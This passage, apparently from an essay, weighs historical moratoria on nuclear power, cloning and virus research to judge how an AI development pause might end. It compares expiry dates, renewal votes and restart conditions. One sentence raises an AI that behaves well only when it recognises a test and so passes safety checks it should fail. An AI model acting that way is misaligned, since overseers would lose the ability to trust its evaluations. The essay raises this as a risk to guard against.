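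Germany's nuclear moratorium is Barnett's main example of a temporary pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident, the government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and a later government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium revived an old plan that had strong support, so it is weak evidence that a pause becomes permanent by itself.

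Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says governments later wrote into the treaty of 1963. But the moratorium ended sooner than its supporters wanted, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty was narrower, since it allowed underground tests, but that ban lasted for decades.

### Why some pauses ended

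The two research pauses that ended were each aimed at a specific hazard that officials or scientists could write rules to control. The researchers who had stopped work wanted to start again, and a small number of people had the power to let them. By contrast, many supporters of cloning bans object to cloned babies as such, so a safer technique would not satisfy them. Few people want a cloned baby badly enough to campaign for one, and infertile couples have other options. German opponents of nuclear power wanted it ended permanently, and other kinds of power station continued to supply electricity.

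These cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. But they suggest that a pause is more likely to end if it covers only a few dangerous activities, if powerful people want it to end, and if its supporters would accept some set of safeguards as enough.

A pause on AI is unlikely to be forgotten because, as with recombinant DNA, many groups want the technology developed. Companies and their investors want better models, scientists and patients hope to benefit from them, and governments see them as a source of power. If one country pauses alone, a rival will eventually catch up and put pressure on it to resume.

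In other ways AI is more like nuclear power. A pause on frontier models would stop the AI industry's central activity, and some supporters of a pause, including Bernie Sanders, want a permanent ban on superintelligence. People will also miss better models less if they can keep using existing ones. That makes a pause less harmful but also easier to extend.

A pause is most at risk of becoming permanent under a tightly enforced international agreement, because development could not continue anywhere. Even then, it might eventually end. Barnett calculates that if a ban on chips made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices could undo the increase in about a decade. He concludes that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. That is a strong objection to attempting a very long pause, but it also implies that such a pause is more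 likely to break down than to last.

### Rules for ending a pause

Legislators can make a pause less likely to become permanent by deciding at the start how it will end. However, any method they choose could also end the pause too soon.

The simplest way to end a pause is to give it an expiry date. The Swiss ban on new nuclear plants expired on schedule, and in 2003 voters refused to extend it for another ten years. Utilities applied to build new plants in 2008, but the government suspended the applications after Fukushima, and in 2017 voters approved a law banning new plants. The expiry made new plants permissible again, but it didn't guarantee investment or lasting public support.

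A pause with a fixed end date would end regardless of how safe AI had become. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, a two-year pause ends with a risk of 32 per cent, more than three times the level at which people now alive should stop waiting. Companies that know the date can also prepare to start the largest training runs they can afford on the day the limits end.

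A renewal vote lets legislators extend the pause if the danger remains. If they cannot agree, the default set in the law determines whether the pause continues. In the United States, either house of Congress can end a pause that requires renewal, or prolong one that lasts until repeal, by not passing a bill.

Votes to extend a temporary ban can become routine. Israel banned human reproductive cloning for five years in 1999, and its parliament has extended the ban more than once. But a vote can also make a ban more precise. Australia's 2002 law on cloning required an independent review within three years, after which parliament allowed scientists to clone embryos for research but kept the ban on cloning babies.

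Repeated votes could also end an AI pause by accident. If each annual renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of passing ten in a row would be only 35 per cent. A change of majority or a successful lobbying campaign could end the pause while the risk was still high.

Restart conditions tie the end of a pause to what people have learned. They might require companies to protect their models from theft, or outside assessors to agree that the risk of the next training run is below a stated level. Conditions that require proof may never be met, as Barnett fears, while companies can satisfy overly easy ones on paper. The American pause on virus research ended once officials had a review procedure, although they had not shown that the research was safe. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some experts told CIDRAP that the new framework left key questions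 open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. If a condition relies on testing, an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test could also pass when it should fail.

Some conditions concern rivals instead of safety, such as Lifland's plan to resume slowly if talks with China fail. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes something similar for a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). The company would stop work on capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause did not lead others to stop. Keeping the staff would make it easier to start again. Irving admits that such a plan requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence. If a rival had not responded after three months, its board might still be debating, but a company eager to resume would probably assume the rival had refused.

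Ending a short pause too soon may do less harm if people are willing to pause again. *ai pause the case for asap* argues that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing later. A pause that ended when its supporters had promised would also be evidence against the objection that a temporary pause would become permanent, and could win over people who oppose a longer pause because of that fear. These benefits matter only if the first restart does not lead straight to a disaster.

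Legislators could combine these rules. For example, a pause might expire after two years unless independent assessors found that the risk was still above a published level, in which case officials could extend it by a year at a time. When the pause ended, the limit on training compute could rise in stages, so that people had time to react to each new model. Legislators would also have to decide in advance whether the pause continues or ends if the assessors can't tell whether the risk is above the level. That choice depends on whether they are more worried about pausing for too long or restarting too soon.
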